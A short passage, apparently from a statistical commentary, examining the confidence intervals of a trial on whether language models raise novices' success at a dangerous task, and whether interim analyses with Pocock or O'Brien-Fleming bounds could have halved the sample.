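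Whether half the participants would have been enough to clear the models depends on what counts as dangerous. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Their 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which rules out an increase of 15 points, the METR post's example of a larger effect. But the interval for the ratio of the two rates extends to 2.6, so the trial cannot rule out the possibility that language models double a novice's chance of success.

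With half as many people and two successes in each group, the ordinary interval would have been about ±13 points, which still excludes a 15-point increase. Allowing for two looks at the data widens it to about ±14.5 points with Pocock's bound and about ±20 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the researchers had chosen Pocock's bound and a danger threshold of 15 points beforehand, they could have narrowly ruled out that increase after the first batch and skipped the second.
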